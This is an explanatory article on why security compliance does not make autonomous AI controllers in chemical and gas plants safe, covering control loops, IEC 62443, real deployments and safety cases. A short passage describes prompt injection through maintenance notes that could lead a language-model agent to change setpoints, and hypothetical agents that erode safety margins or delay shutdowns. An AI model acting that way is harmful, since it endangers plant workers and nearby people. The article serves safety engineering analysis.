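# Safety cases and security models for autonomous AI in industrial control systems

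## Industrial control systems and the AI that acts on them

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, software and operator stations that run a physical process in, for example, an oil refinery, a gas plant or a chemical reactor. It is a form of operational technology (OT), computing that monitors or changes physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. A fault in a control system can lose data or money, as in an office system, but it can also burst a vessel or release a toxic gas. Engineers therefore surrounded control systems with separate safeguards long before anyone connected an AI system to one.

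AI systems now adjust valves and setpoints (the target values that controllers hold) in working chemical and gas plants. Suppliers and plant owners can offer two kinds of assurance about them. A security model describes a system's assets, potential attackers and trust boundaries, and the controls it uses to resist unauthorised or malicious action. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Whether a good example of one also provides the other kind of assurance depends on how plant control works and how much of the plant the AI system can adjust.

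### From sensor to valve

Plants run on control loops. A sensor measures some quantity, for example the temperature in a vessel. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and computes a correction, the correction moves a valve, the process responds, and the sensor picks up the result. The usual rule for computing the correction is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, traces to a 1922 proposal by Nicolas Minorsky. With e for the gap between setpoint and measurement, the controller's output is

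output = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The first term responds to the current gap, the second to the gap accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. Engineers tune the three constants for each loop.

Many plants run advanced process control (APC) on top of their PID loops. APC software uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond, and sends new setpoints to the loops in real time. These plants therefore already use software that changes setpoints without human approval. According to Yokogawa, PID copes badly with changes in weather and raw material, and APC does not adapt to sudden vaporisation or large shifts in composition. Yokogawa sells an AI alternative and has an interest in stressing these limits, but most plants do still have some loops that people operate by hand.

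In a large plant, all this is usually part of a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers with shared operator screens. *Yokogawa Updates DCS, Invests In Robotic Plant Monitoring* lists its main parts as the operator interface, data collection, the controllers and alarm management. Safety engineers use the more general term "basic process control system" for the ordinary automatic control that keeps a plant at its operating targets. The operator watches the screens, changes setpoints, handles start-ups and takes over the loops that automation cannot manage.

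An alarm signals that a measurement has crossed a limit and that somebody should act. It doesn't change the plant, so it helps only if the operator notices it, understands it and has time to respond. Operators in many control rooms see far too many alarms. Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026) describes how the Rompetrol Rafinare refinery used Emerson's software to remove nuisance alarms. If the refinery could do without 95% of its alarms, its operators had presumably been learning to ignore most of them.

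The safety instrumented system (SIS) is the next layer of protection after the alarms. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it forces the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, which engineers call a trip. The separation is meant to keep a broken temperature sensor in the basic process control system from also giving the SIS a wrong reading. Standards grade how reliable a safety function must be in four safety integrity levels. An interlock is a simpler rule that blocks a dangerous combination, such as a pump starting against a closed valve, and it often runs in the DCS.

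The last device in the chain is a mechanical relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure in the vessel lifts it. The valve needs no software, network or electricity, so no AI system can command it to stay shut. Engineers size it for a particular worst case, and it may be too small if the plant reaches a worse state. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop an initiating event from becoming an accident and that works independently of whatever caused the event. A relief valve usually qualifies, but an alarm that takes its reading from the same failed sensor as the controller does not.

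### An example reactor

Real plants seldom publish their limits, so this example uses an invented reactor with illustrative numbers. A liquid feed reacts inside a vessel and gives off heat, which cooling water carries away. The normal temperature is 80 °C. An alarm sounds at 90 °C. At 100 °C the SIS trips the reactor, using its own valves to shut off the feed and turn the cooling fully on. At 120 °C the reaction produces heat faster than any available cooling can remove it, so nobody can stop the runaway.

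An AI agent sets the reactor's feed and cooling once a minute by sending two flow setpoints to the basic process control system. If one setpoint is wrong (too much feed or too little cooling), the reactor heats up by 0.5 °C a minute. If both are wrong, it heats up by 2 °C a minute. If the reactor starts at 80 °C, nobody intervenes and the trip does not work, it reaches the following temperatures.

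| Temperature reached | One wrong setting | Both settings wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90 °C, alarm | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 °C, automatic trip | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 120 °C, unrecoverable runaway | 80 minutes | 20 minutes |

With one wrong setting, the operator has 20 minutes between the alarm and the trip, which is enough time to investigate and perhaps phone someone. With both wrong, the operator has five. The two errors together heat the reactor four times as fast as one alone. An engineer who tested each setting separately and added the results would predict only twice as fast, and would therefore expect the operator to have ten minutes. The combination is also more plausible than if two people each controlled a valve, because a single agent chooses both settings and one bad temperature reading could push both in the wrong direction.

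The table simplifies by assuming constant heating rates. Reaction rates rise steeply with temperature, so a real runaway speeds up, and the table overstates how long the last 20 degrees take.

### Safety and security, hazard and risk

Safety concerns harm to people, property or the environment from any cause, such as a worn valve, a design mistake, a tired operator or a bad output from an AI model. Security concerns deliberate or unauthorised action. Suppose the agent in the example reactor never encountered a heat wave in training and sets the cooling too low on the hottest day of the year. The reactor heats up, which is a safety problem even though nobody has broken in. An intruder who copies a month of production records without changing any settings breaches security but leaves the reactor as safe as before. An intruder who changes the cooling setpoint creates both a security problem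 and a safety problem.

A hazard is a plant condition that can lead to harm, such as the example's reactor running above 100 °C with feed still flowing. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A second, independent trip would lower the risk without removing the hazard, whereas a less reactive feed might remove the hazard. An AI controller mostly doesn't change the chemistry, so the worst things that can happen in the plant are largely the ones engineers had already identified. It changes which sequences of events can lead to those outcomes and how often those sequences might occur.

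### How much the AI may change

Control authority is the set of plant variables an AI system may change without a person's approval. At the lowest level, that set is empty and the AI only gives advice. The AI at this level is typically a learned predictor, a model fitted to past plant data that estimates something no instrument measures directly or flags patterns that seem abnormal. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* describes a start-up selling models that learn how thousands of process variables normally move together and flag departures before conventional alarms go off. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) describes AI agents for Emerson's Ovation control system that also help operators resolve problems. Bad advice can affect the plant only if a person acts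 on it. This protects the plant if the operator has the time and knowledge to disagree, but much less if the advice has been right for a year and the operator has stopped checking.

The next step is authority over setpoints, which the agent in the example reactor has. It sets a target flow for the cooling water, and an ordinary PID loop moves the valve to deliver it. Engineers can cap the setpoint, and the loop keeps correcting for small disturbances. APC has long held this kind of authority, but a learned model adds behaviour that nobody wrote down as an equation beforehand.

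When the AI moves valves directly, its output replaces the PID loop's output. The best-known plant deployments of this kind use reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Since trial and error on a live plant would be expensive and possibly dangerous, developers do the early training on a simulator. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, in comments accompanying Yokogawa (2023), calls the design of the reward function "the key to reinforcement learning". If the reward counts steam and product quality but not valve wear, the controller is not trained to limit that wear.

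An AI system with authority over control logic could rewrite the programs that the controllers run, or move alarm limits and interlocks. This work suits a language-model agent, a system that can operate other software and is built around a model that generates text and code. Controller programs use standard languages, defined in the international standard IEC 61131-3, and a model that writes code can write those too. Authority over logic differs from authority over setpoints or valves because the AI can change which variables it controls, so an engineer cannot rely on a fixed list of them.

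Authority over one setpoint on a reactor can do more damage than direct control of a valve on a rinse-water tank, and the range and speed of the permitted changes matter as much as their type, so these steps should not be read as a scale of danger. Product names are also an unreliable guide to what a system does. AZoRobotics' *Yokogawa to Release OpreX Universal Autonomous Control System R1.01* (2026) describes a programmable controller for small and medium-sized plants and associates "autonomous" with its ability to diagnose its own hardware faults and recover stored data. Yokogawa uses the word much more broadly in its plans for the CENTUM control system, which describe a progression from showing operators future scenarios to software that controls the plant and tries to bring it back to a steady state even in unforeseen situations.

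### What is running

The best-documented case is a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Its liquid level has to stay steady, and the company wants to use as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. Neither the DCS nor APC had managed this, so operators moved two valves by hand, about every 15 minutes according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored.

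Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the stages of the project, which began in August 2020. Yokogawa first built a simulator of the plant and trained its reinforcement-learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), on it. Operators then entered the AI's proposed valve positions into the DCS themselves, and the AI moved the valves directly only after this advice stage. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said in the talk that Control Global covered that the advice stage lasted six months. When engineers found the model's behaviour hard to explain, or its energy benefit unclear, they sent it back for more training.

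The AI ran the two valves without a break for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of changes. Sakura reported no manual takeover and no product outside specification. But a member of the production team recalled several phone calls from colleagues asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of.

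ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa announced the formal adoption of the system in March 2023, after a test of almost a year in which the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. The companies reported that the system used 40% less steam than manual control. A Yokogawa footnote gives the baseline as the steam previously needed to maintain the liquid level, so the figure is not a 40% saving for the whole plant. Sakura said that by 2026 the system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model, though estimating the risk of rare accidents from such a record is a hard statistical problem.

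It is unclear which model produced this record. In the 2023 announcement, Yokogawa lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model" could stay in use after the plant's maintenance shutdown. In its later account, Yokogawa describes a new, more stable version that started up in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Both may be true if the two passages refer to different shutdowns or if the revision was slight. Anyone who wants to use the operating hours as evidence would need to know how many belong to the version now running.

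ENEOS Materials kept its alarms, interlocks and safety systems active, constrained the AI with rule-based limits, and let operators switch it off. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Sakura. Plant staff told Yokogawa that they had no worries, since they could stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation. On this column, however, normal operation meant a person adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. The fallback depends on operators remembering how to do that, and after four years of automatic running, some may never have done it. Neither account mentions practice runs without the AI.

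The second deployment is larger and its results are more provisional. On 28 October 2025, Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced that several FKDPP agents were working together at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control acid gas removal, in which an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas and steam then regenerates the solution. Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, so an error could endanger people as well as waste energy. The companies' statement, published in Gas Processing News as *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, describes a three-phase introduction, again starting with simulator training, and a connection to the existing CENTUM system to use the plant's safety functions. The companies reported 10–15% less amine and steam, around 5% less electricity and fewer manual interventions. As with the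 first deployment, these are the companies' own figures, and they described them as initial results, with a detailed evaluation still under way. The statement does not explain how the agents coordinate, or what the others do when one of them fails. This gap matters because Fadhili has several interacting agents, and the example reactor heats four times as fast with two interacting settings as with one.

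In November 2026, AI control became a standard product for Yokogawa's customers instead of a special project. *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a release of CENTUM, on sale from 19 November, that supports "AI control" and includes AI functions as standard. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) adds that the AI runs as a block inside the field controller, the same device that executes the PID loops, and that operators watch it from their usual screens like a PID loop. AI agents write that French news service and no person reads the articles before publication, so these details need confirmation. If they are right, an AI controller will look to the operator much like any other loop, which makes it easier to use but may also make it easier to forget that it was trained on a simulator.

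Yokogawa announced CENTUM in 1975 as the world's first DCS, according to H2Tech's *Yokogawa releases next generation of CENTUM VP integrated production control system* (2025). AZoRobotics reports that the company has since supplied about 31,000 of these systems in 120 countries. That figure gives a rough idea of how far a standard function could spread, but it doesn't measure how many plants have switched the function on, and it includes systems from five decades, some of which must have been retired.

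Honeywell, an American supplier, has started with the control room. In June 2025, *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (2025) announced a proof of concept with the petrochemical company Borouge for an AI-driven control room, intended for full-scale, real-time operation. Honeywell (2026) introduced the resulting product, Experion Cognition, in June 2026 after a live demonstration at Borouge's Ruwais site in Abu Dhabi, with commercial sales due in the third quarter of that year. The product makes both recommendations and "automated decisions", and Honeywell describes agents that act on the operator's behalf when something abnormal happens. Honeywell does not say which variables those agents may change without approval or what type of model they use. The extent of their control authority is therefore unclear, and could well differ between customers.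 The plan for Forge Cognition, a similarly named product for buildings, is more cautious. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, reports the technology chief's statement that humans will run it for now.

Honeywell reports that in several pilots the platform made predictions an average of 5–10 minutes before alarm incidents, and gives no other performance figure. Without a rate of false warnings, this figure is hard to judge, because a system that warned constantly would also warn before every incident. The value of the extra minutes depends on the plant. In the example reactor with one wrong setting, a warning ten minutes before the alarm would come at 85 °C and give the operator 30 minutes before the trip instead of 20. With both settings wrong, the temperature climbs from 80 °C to the alarm point in five minutes, so a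 warning more than five minutes before the alarm would have to come before the agent made its mistake.

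## What a security model covers, and why a secure AI can still be unsafe

A security model first lists the assets that an attacker might want to steal, alter or disable. In a plant, these include the controllers, the programs they run and the readings they act on. The model then describes the expected attackers, who may range from a resentful employee to a state intelligence service. It also identifies the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one, and the properties that the assets must keep, usually confidentiality, integrity and availability. Finally, it specifies controls, such as passwords, firewalls and signed messages, that should preserve those properties against the listed attackers.

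In the example reactor, the assets include the temperature reading, the agent's model file, the two flow setpoints and the SIS. One trust boundary runs between the agent and the basic process control system, because a command that crosses it changes how much feed or water flows. An attacker might be a contractor with a remote login. Integrity matters most at this boundary, since the setpoints that arrive must be the ones the agent sent. A digital signature on each message would be a suitable control.

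### Zones, conduits and security levels

The main international standard for this work is IEC 62443, a series that the International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop together. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from an industry alliance that supports the series, lists eight parts published by June 2025 and six still to come.

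The standard divides a plant into zones, which are groups of assets with similar security needs, and conduits, which are groups of communication channels that connect zones. According to IEC's summary, part 3-2 covers this division and uses a risk assessment to set a target security level for each zone and conduit. The four levels represent increasingly strong attackers, and the detailed rules, such as the one for how people log in to a component, get stricter as the level rises.

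| Security level | What the zone must withstand | How people log in |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | With an identity that a group may share |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means and general skills | With a personal identity |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems | With a personal identity and at least two forms of proof |
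| SL 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources and strong motivation | As for SL 3 |

Security levels are easy to confuse with the safety integrity levels of an SIS, which also run from 1 to 4. A safety integrity level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities, whereas a security level corresponds to a type of attacker. No formula converts one into the other, so a trip system at security level 4 could still have a valve that sticks one time in five.

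Lecture notes from LMU (2026) describe an example plant with security targets of SL 2 for the office network, SL 3 for the control zone and SL 4 for the safety zone. The reactor's owner could adopt the same targets and give the agent its own zone at SL 3. An intruder on the agent's server would then still have to cross a conduit to reach the controllers. The detailed rules for all these zones are grouped under seven foundational requirements, which at the reactor would mean roughly the following.

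| Foundational requirement | Meaning at the example reactor |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | The control system accepts setpoints only from a sender that proves it is the agent |
| Use control | The agent can write its two setpoints and nothing else |
| System integrity | Nobody has altered the model, the controller programs or the setpoints in transit |
| Data confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read the recipe or the production records |
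| Restricted data flow | No message from the agent can reach the SIS |
| Timely response to events | Logs record each setpoint, and staff learn of violations in time to act |
| Resource availability | A flood of traffic or a crashed server does not stop the basic control loops |

### The Purdue levels and NIST's guide

The older Purdue model, developed at Purdue University in the early 1990s, sorts equipment by its distance from the process. Sensors and valves are at Level 0, controllers at Level 1, operator stations and other local supervision at Level 2, and site-wide systems such as production databases at Level 3. Office and corporate networks are at Levels 4 and 5.

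The US standards institute NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels. Under these rules, an office computer at Level 4 could not connect directly to a reactor controller at Level 1. The guide also describes one-way gateways, which let data through in only one direction. This suits an AI adviser that reads plant data from outside, but an agent that sends setpoints must also send data in.

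The agent's level therefore matters. If it runs on a server at Level 3, its commands pass through at least one boundary where a firewall can monitor them. Yokogawa's newest CENTUM release reportedly runs its AI inside the field controller, at Level 1. When setpoints never leave the controller, there are fewer places where an attacker can tamper with them, but also fewer where defenders can inspect them.

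For OT, NIST puts integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality and calls safety "an overarching priority". It says security programmes should be part of wider safety and reliability programmes, and it counts natural disasters and honest mistakes as threats, as well as hostile governments. Its main protective objectives are narrower. They cover access to the network and equipment, the exploitation of individual components and the unauthorised modification of data, but not an authorised modification that is wrong.

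### Zero trust

A firewall between levels does little against an intruder who is already inside a level. Zero trust is a security approach that gives users and devices no trust based on their position in the network and checks each access request anew. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other US departments and agencies, bases those checks on identity, context and risk. It tells designers to assume that an attacker has already got in.

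Zero trust as practiced in offices would cause trouble in a plant, so much of the guide covers how to adapt it. Older controllers often cannot verify who is sending them commands, so CISA recommends a jump host, a hardened computer through which every remote session must pass. It generally prefers signing messages to encrypting them, because unencrypted communications need not stop when a certificate expires. It also insists on emergency access, because a login rule that locks an operator out during a process upset would be dangerous.

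The most useful idea for the reactor is to set permissions for each data point. The owner can let the agent read the temperature, write two flow setpoints and do nothing else. The network then enforces limits on the agent's control authority that would otherwise only be stated in a design document. CISA describes zero trust as working alongside safety protocols and explicitly rejects using it to replace them.

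### What full compliance would establish at the reactor

If the owner follows all of this advice and an auditor finds no gaps, the owner could claim, with some confidence against attackers up to SL 3, that each setpoint came from the agent and was not changed on the way. The owner could also claim that the agent runs the approved version of its model and cannot interfere with the trip at 100 °C. The claim about the temperature reading would be weaker. NIST notes that many Level 0 devices cannot authenticate themselves, so a signature may authenticate the reading only from the controller onwards.

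Suppose the agent gets both settings wrong on the hottest day of the year, and the SIS trips the reactor after ten minutes. By then the agent has sent about ten pairs of setpoints, all of which passed the identity, permission and integrity checks. The security design helps by preventing the agent from interfering with the trip, but it provides no evidence that the cooling is sufficient.

Authentic data can mislead the agent too. If a reactor is heating at 2 °C a minute, a correctly signed reading of 80 °C that is ten minutes old is now 20 °C too low. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Sinclair Koelemij, 2026) uses the term "control integrity" for the wider property that the whole chain of data, decision and action keeps the process within its intended limits, even when some data is late or doubtful.

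### The joint guidance of December 2025

Security agencies know about this gap. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for the owners of critical infrastructure. It defines safety as physical safety and security as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and gives advice on both.

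The guidance places predictive models mostly at Purdue Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the plant. It says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies doubt the reliability of these models because they can fabricate plausible but false answers. Language models have improved a great deal since the guidance was published, but a better average score does not show how often a model would invent a reading that a safety decision depends on.

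The advice is less clear about what counts as a safety decision. On a narrow reading, it keeps language models out of the SIS and out of decisions about when to trip. On a broad reading, it also rules out a language model that chooses the reactor's cooling setpoint, since a wrong choice can heat the vessel to its trip point. The broad reading fits the agencies' reasoning better, but a supplier would probably prefer the narrow one.

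The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They warn that when an AI acts on the process directly, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". At the example reactor, approving every action would mean reviewing 2,880 setpoints a day, too many for an operator to consider each one carefully. The guidance also suggests intervention points for AI that rewrites control logic, where a threshold or a second sensor would bring in a person. This would be more practical at the reactor. If the agent needed approval whenever the temperature passed 85 °C, the operator would have 30 minutes before the trip if one setting were wrong, and seven and a half minutes if both were.

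CISA and its partners also discuss risks that don't involve intruders, such as models that grow less accurate as the plant changes, false alarms that distract operators, and staff who forget how to run equipment by hand. They want every AI-enabled process to have a way back to conventional automation or manual control, and want owners to set thresholds for switching back. They tell owners to add the AI's failure states to their functional safety procedures. Training should teach operators to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses.

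The guidance is of limited help with an agent like the reactor's. Its worked example is a predictive maintenance system for a generator, where the stated risk is that the owner replaces equipment too early. It also recommends pushing data out of the plant so that the AI needs no standing connection into it. This is sound advice for a system that only makes recommendations, but an outside system that sends a setpoint every minute cannot follow it. The more fundamental problem is that the guidance calls for "sufficient testing" before an AI enters production but leaves the owner to decide how much that is. It is also voluntary, and it acknowledges that AI systems may not meet the safety standards such plants require. An owner could follow every item and still lack an argument that the reactor will stay below 100 °C.

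### The argument from authorised action

The reactor's failure on the hot day is an instance of a general argument.

1. Security controls decide who may act on the plant and by what route.
2. The AI has permission to act.
3. Some of the actions it has permission to take are hazardous in some plant states.
4. Security controls do not judge actions against the state of the plant.

An AI can therefore satisfy every security control and still take a hazardous action, so evidence of security does not establish safety. One possible case is enough to support this conclusion. Such cases may or may not be common, and a secure AI may be very safe.

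Muhammad Ali Khan's *Why Agentic AI Needs a Safety Case, Not Just a Security Model* (January 2026) makes a version of this argument to control-system security professionals. Khan writes that access control, network segmentation, intrusion detection and patching are necessary, but that they "assume that the system's internal behavior is predictable and controllable". That assumption fails for an AI agent that plans and acts for itself. Even without an intruder, the agent might change chemical flow rates to raise throughput and use up the safety margin, or delay a shutdown that a machine badly needs. Khan proposes a safety case that covers hazards, risks, mitigations and evidence. The article is a short blog post with hypothetical examples, so its argument rests on its reasoning.

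Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues that an AI that understands how a reactor works need not be dangerous, but may be if it has the authority to change the reactor's operation. In Koelemij's account, AI safety researchers try to make the AI trustworthy, while process safety engineers assume that every operator, sensor and controller will eventually be wrong and check whether the plant would survive the error. A runaway reaction can follow the same physical course whether a tired operator, a software defect or an attacker started it, so Koelemij wants independent protection layers to stay outside the AI's authority. The article also calls for a combined discipline of "cyber-physical risk engineering", which Koelemij teaches professionally.

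Khan and Koelemij draw the line between security and safety differently. Khan treats hazards from autonomous decisions as separate from security breaches. Koelemij thinks this separation no longer holds once an AI has authority over the process, because an attacker could corrupt the AI's objective and leave it running normally while it slowly moves the plant towards danger. Both positions support the view that protecting the AI from attack is not enough, though Koelemij's gives security staff a larger role in fixing the problem.

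### How well the premises hold

Access control falls short because it determines whether the agent may send a command, not whether the command is a good one. Khan's explanation of why security falls short is partly wrong, because access control doesn't depend on predictable behaviour. A permission that stops the agent writing to the SIS works however strangely the agent behaves, and zero trust assumes that something inside the network has already gone wrong.

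The owner can also reduce the agent's permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, each user gets only the access that its job requires. If the agent controlled the cooling and a person set the feed, a bad decision by the agent would cause the trip after 40 minutes instead of ten, so a security decision would have made the plant safer. If the owner removed write access, the agent could only give advice, and the second premise would be false.

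However, least privilege still leaves an agent the permissions its task requires, and an agent that must balance feed against cooling needs permission to change both. CISA's guide also recommends access that expires after a limited time, which works for a contractor on a two-hour maintenance visit but not for an agent that acts every minute. The heating rates show why it helps to take away one of the two setpoints, but they come from the reactor's chemistry, which security reviewers have no particular reason to examine.

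Whether any permitted action is hazardous depends on the plant. An agent that fills a tank of rinse water might be unable to hurt anyone within its permitted range. Engineers could try to make the reactor similar by capping the feed and setting a minimum for the cooling, so that no allowed pair of values overheats it. If they succeeded, the third premise would be false, and security controls that protected these limits would provide much of the plant's safety. But engineers would first need a safety analysis to show that the limits still prevent overheating in a heat wave, with an impure feed and with scale on the cooling pipes. If they tested each limit separately, they could also miss a dangerous pair of values. Koelemij makes the same point about actions that are acceptable alone but unsafe in sequence.

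The claim that security controls ignore the state of the plant is the weakest of the four. IEC 62443's rule on input validation requires a component to check the form and content of incoming data that affects control, which can include rejecting a setpoint outside its specified range. Its rule on deterministic output requires a component to put its outputs into a predetermined state when it cannot keep operating normally. *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment, lists changes to both rules.

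CISA's guide describes specification-based detection, in which engineers define the valid behaviour of the system and software flags anything else. The guide compares this to the design of simple safety systems. For example, a rule that flagged any cut in cooling while the reactor was above 85 °C would check a command against the plant's state. Security controls can therefore include such checks, but security standards do not generally require them. Where an owner adds them, the limits have to come from process engineering. CISA says that predicting a command's effect on the process requires a sophisticated understanding of the system.

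Even a good rule of this kind would not replace the trip. CISA describes such a rule as a way to detect trouble, so it may raise an alert without stopping the command. If both settings are wrong, someone then has at most ten minutes to act. Unlike a trip function, a detection rule in a network monitor normally has no target for how often it may fail when needed. It may also read the temperature from the same sensor as the agent.

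### What AI changes

Conventional controllers, too, can be secure but unsafe. A PID loop with a badly chosen constant or a stuck temperature sensor can overheat a reactor without an intruder, while acting entirely within its permissions. Engineers developed functional safety to guard against such failures. It is the discipline of making sure that protective equipment works when the plant needs it, and its basic standard is IEC 61508. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) gives guidance on applying IEC 61508 together with the security standard, IEC 62443. Plants need this guidance because meeting the security standard does not by itself make them safe.

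The argument from authorised action therefore applies to any controller, and doesn't imply that AI is uniquely dangerous. An AI controller needs the same separate assurance of safety as any other, and differs mainly in how hard that assurance is to provide.

A PID controller adds three terms, so an engineer can work out by hand how it will respond to a given history of readings. A learned controller may have thousands of fitted parameters, and the engineer usually has to run it to find out what it does. Many trained controllers give the same output every time they receive the same input, but they can still surprise engineers because nobody has tried most of the inputs. Khan calls these surprises emergent behaviour, which makes them sound more mysterious than they are. Language models are even harder to predict because, as CISA and its partners note, engineers usually build some randomness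 into the models' output.

A learned controller may also use data from more of the plant than a single control loop does. Koelemij points out that it can infer the state of the process, choose among actions and pursue an objective, all from data that might be stale or inconsistent. An earlier test of the controller may also no longer be valid if the plant's equipment, feed or business targets have changed, or if the model has been updated.

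Security monitoring gets harder too, which partly supports Khan's point about predictability. NIST observes that OT network traffic is usually more repeatable than office traffic, which helps monitoring software detect attacks. ISAGCA lists more predictable failure modes among the features that distinguish control systems from IT. The AI's unfamiliar valve moves worried some staff at Yokkaichi, and monitoring software would have to classify such moves with less context than the staff had. Operators will learn to ignore the software if it flags every unfamiliar move, but if its owner trains it to accept such moves, it may also accept an attacker's.

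Controlling who may act is less clear-cut when the agent is a language model, because text in a maintenance note or an equipment manual can work as an instruction to the model. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone without permission to change a setpoint could write a note that leads an agent with that permission to change it.

### An overloaded transformer

Khan's grid example supports the argument less well than the reactor example. In it, an agent that nobody has hacked reroutes power to run the grid more efficiently and overloads a transformer. But grid operators routinely check commands against the state of the system. Their software compares planned power flows with equipment ratings, and protective relays disconnect equipment that carries too much current. Khan doesn't explain how the agent would get past these checks.

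In a hypothetical example, three transformers, each rated for 100 MW, share a load of 180 MW, so each carries 60 MW. If one fails, the other two can carry 90 MW each. The agent then finds a cheaper route that sends another 60 MW through the same station. Each transformer now carries 80 MW, which is still within its rating, so the command would pass a check against ratings. But if one transformer then fails, the other two must carry 120 MW each, more than they are rated for.

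It is hard to say which action was hazardous. The agent overloaded nothing when it acted, but it used up the margin that would have absorbed the next failure. The danger of a 120 MW load also depends on conditions. A transformer takes time to heat up, so it might carry that load for an hour on a cold night but suffer damage at the end of a hot day. A single fixed limit will be too strict for the cold night or too loose for the hot day.

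The fallback is also worse than the reactor's. The reactor's feed stops and the vessel cools after the SIS trips it. But when a relay disconnects the second transformer to protect it, the third has to carry all 240 MW, so its relay disconnects it too and the customers lose power. The equipment survives, but the outage may put a hospital or a chemical plant on that supply at risk.

Grid planners address this with a rule that the system must withstand the loss of any single component. They call this property "N-1 security", though it has nothing to do with intruders. An owner could build the rule into the gateway that receives the agent's commands at the security boundary. The gateway would then check each command against the state of the grid and reject the 60 MW change, even though the agent had permission to make it. Meeting the access and integrity requirements of IEC 62443 would protect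 the rule from tampering, but it would not show that planning for one failure is enough or that the ratings and temperatures the gateway relies on are correct.

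## What a safety case is and how its argument is built

Security controls can protect a limit on an agent's setpoints, but engineers still have to show, in a safety case, that the limit is the right one. The most widely quoted definition of a safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-56, which sets terms for suppliers to the British armed forces. Its fourth issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The case must be compelling, comprehensible and valid, and it must show that a system is safe for one particular application and operating environment.

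A *structured argument* lets a reader trace every conclusion to the reasons for it. A folder of test reports doesn't qualify, because nobody has stated what the tests prove. The *body of evidence* has to be diverse, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. The ministry does not define the three adjectives, but in their ordinary senses, a case is compelling if it persuades a sceptical reader, comprehensible if the people who run the plant can follow it, and valid if its conclusion follows from evidence about the actual system. Much of the criticism of safety cases starts from the fact that a well-written document can be compelling without being valid.

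In the ministry's usage, a *system* can include people and procedures as well as equipment. At the example reactor, it would cover the vessel, the AI agent, the operator and the instructions for responding to an alarm. The *application* might be steady production of one chemical, which excludes start-ups and cleaning. The *operating environment* is every outside condition that acts on the system, including the temperature on the hottest day of the year, so a safety case that holds for a reactor in Norway may fail for an identical one in Saudi Arabia.

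*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online ASEMS guidance for its project teams, separates the safety case from the report that summarises it. The case consists of all the arguments and evidence, and it changes throughout the system's life. Cases range from a few pages for low-risk equipment to those that meet the extensive requirements for a nuclear licence. The report describes the case at one point in time, and only the report can be signed.

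### What "acceptably safe" means

No reactor is free of risk, so the ministry calls a reactor "safe" when someone has reduced its risk far enough. A broadly acceptable risk is so low that people may simply tolerate it, while an unacceptable risk is one they take only in exceptional circumstances. A tolerable risk lies between the two, and an owner may run it only after showing that it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A risk is ALARP when the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The ministry's definition of "safe" also requires a demonstration, so a reactor that has never come near an accident does not yet qualify if nobody has shown why.

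Suppose a second, independent trip for the example reactor would cost £60,000 over its life and prevent harm worth £40,000. The owner could leave it out under an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the owner should install it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the trip cost £4 million, a hundred times the benefit, the owner could probably refuse. The ministry gives no ratio, so the cases in between require judgement.

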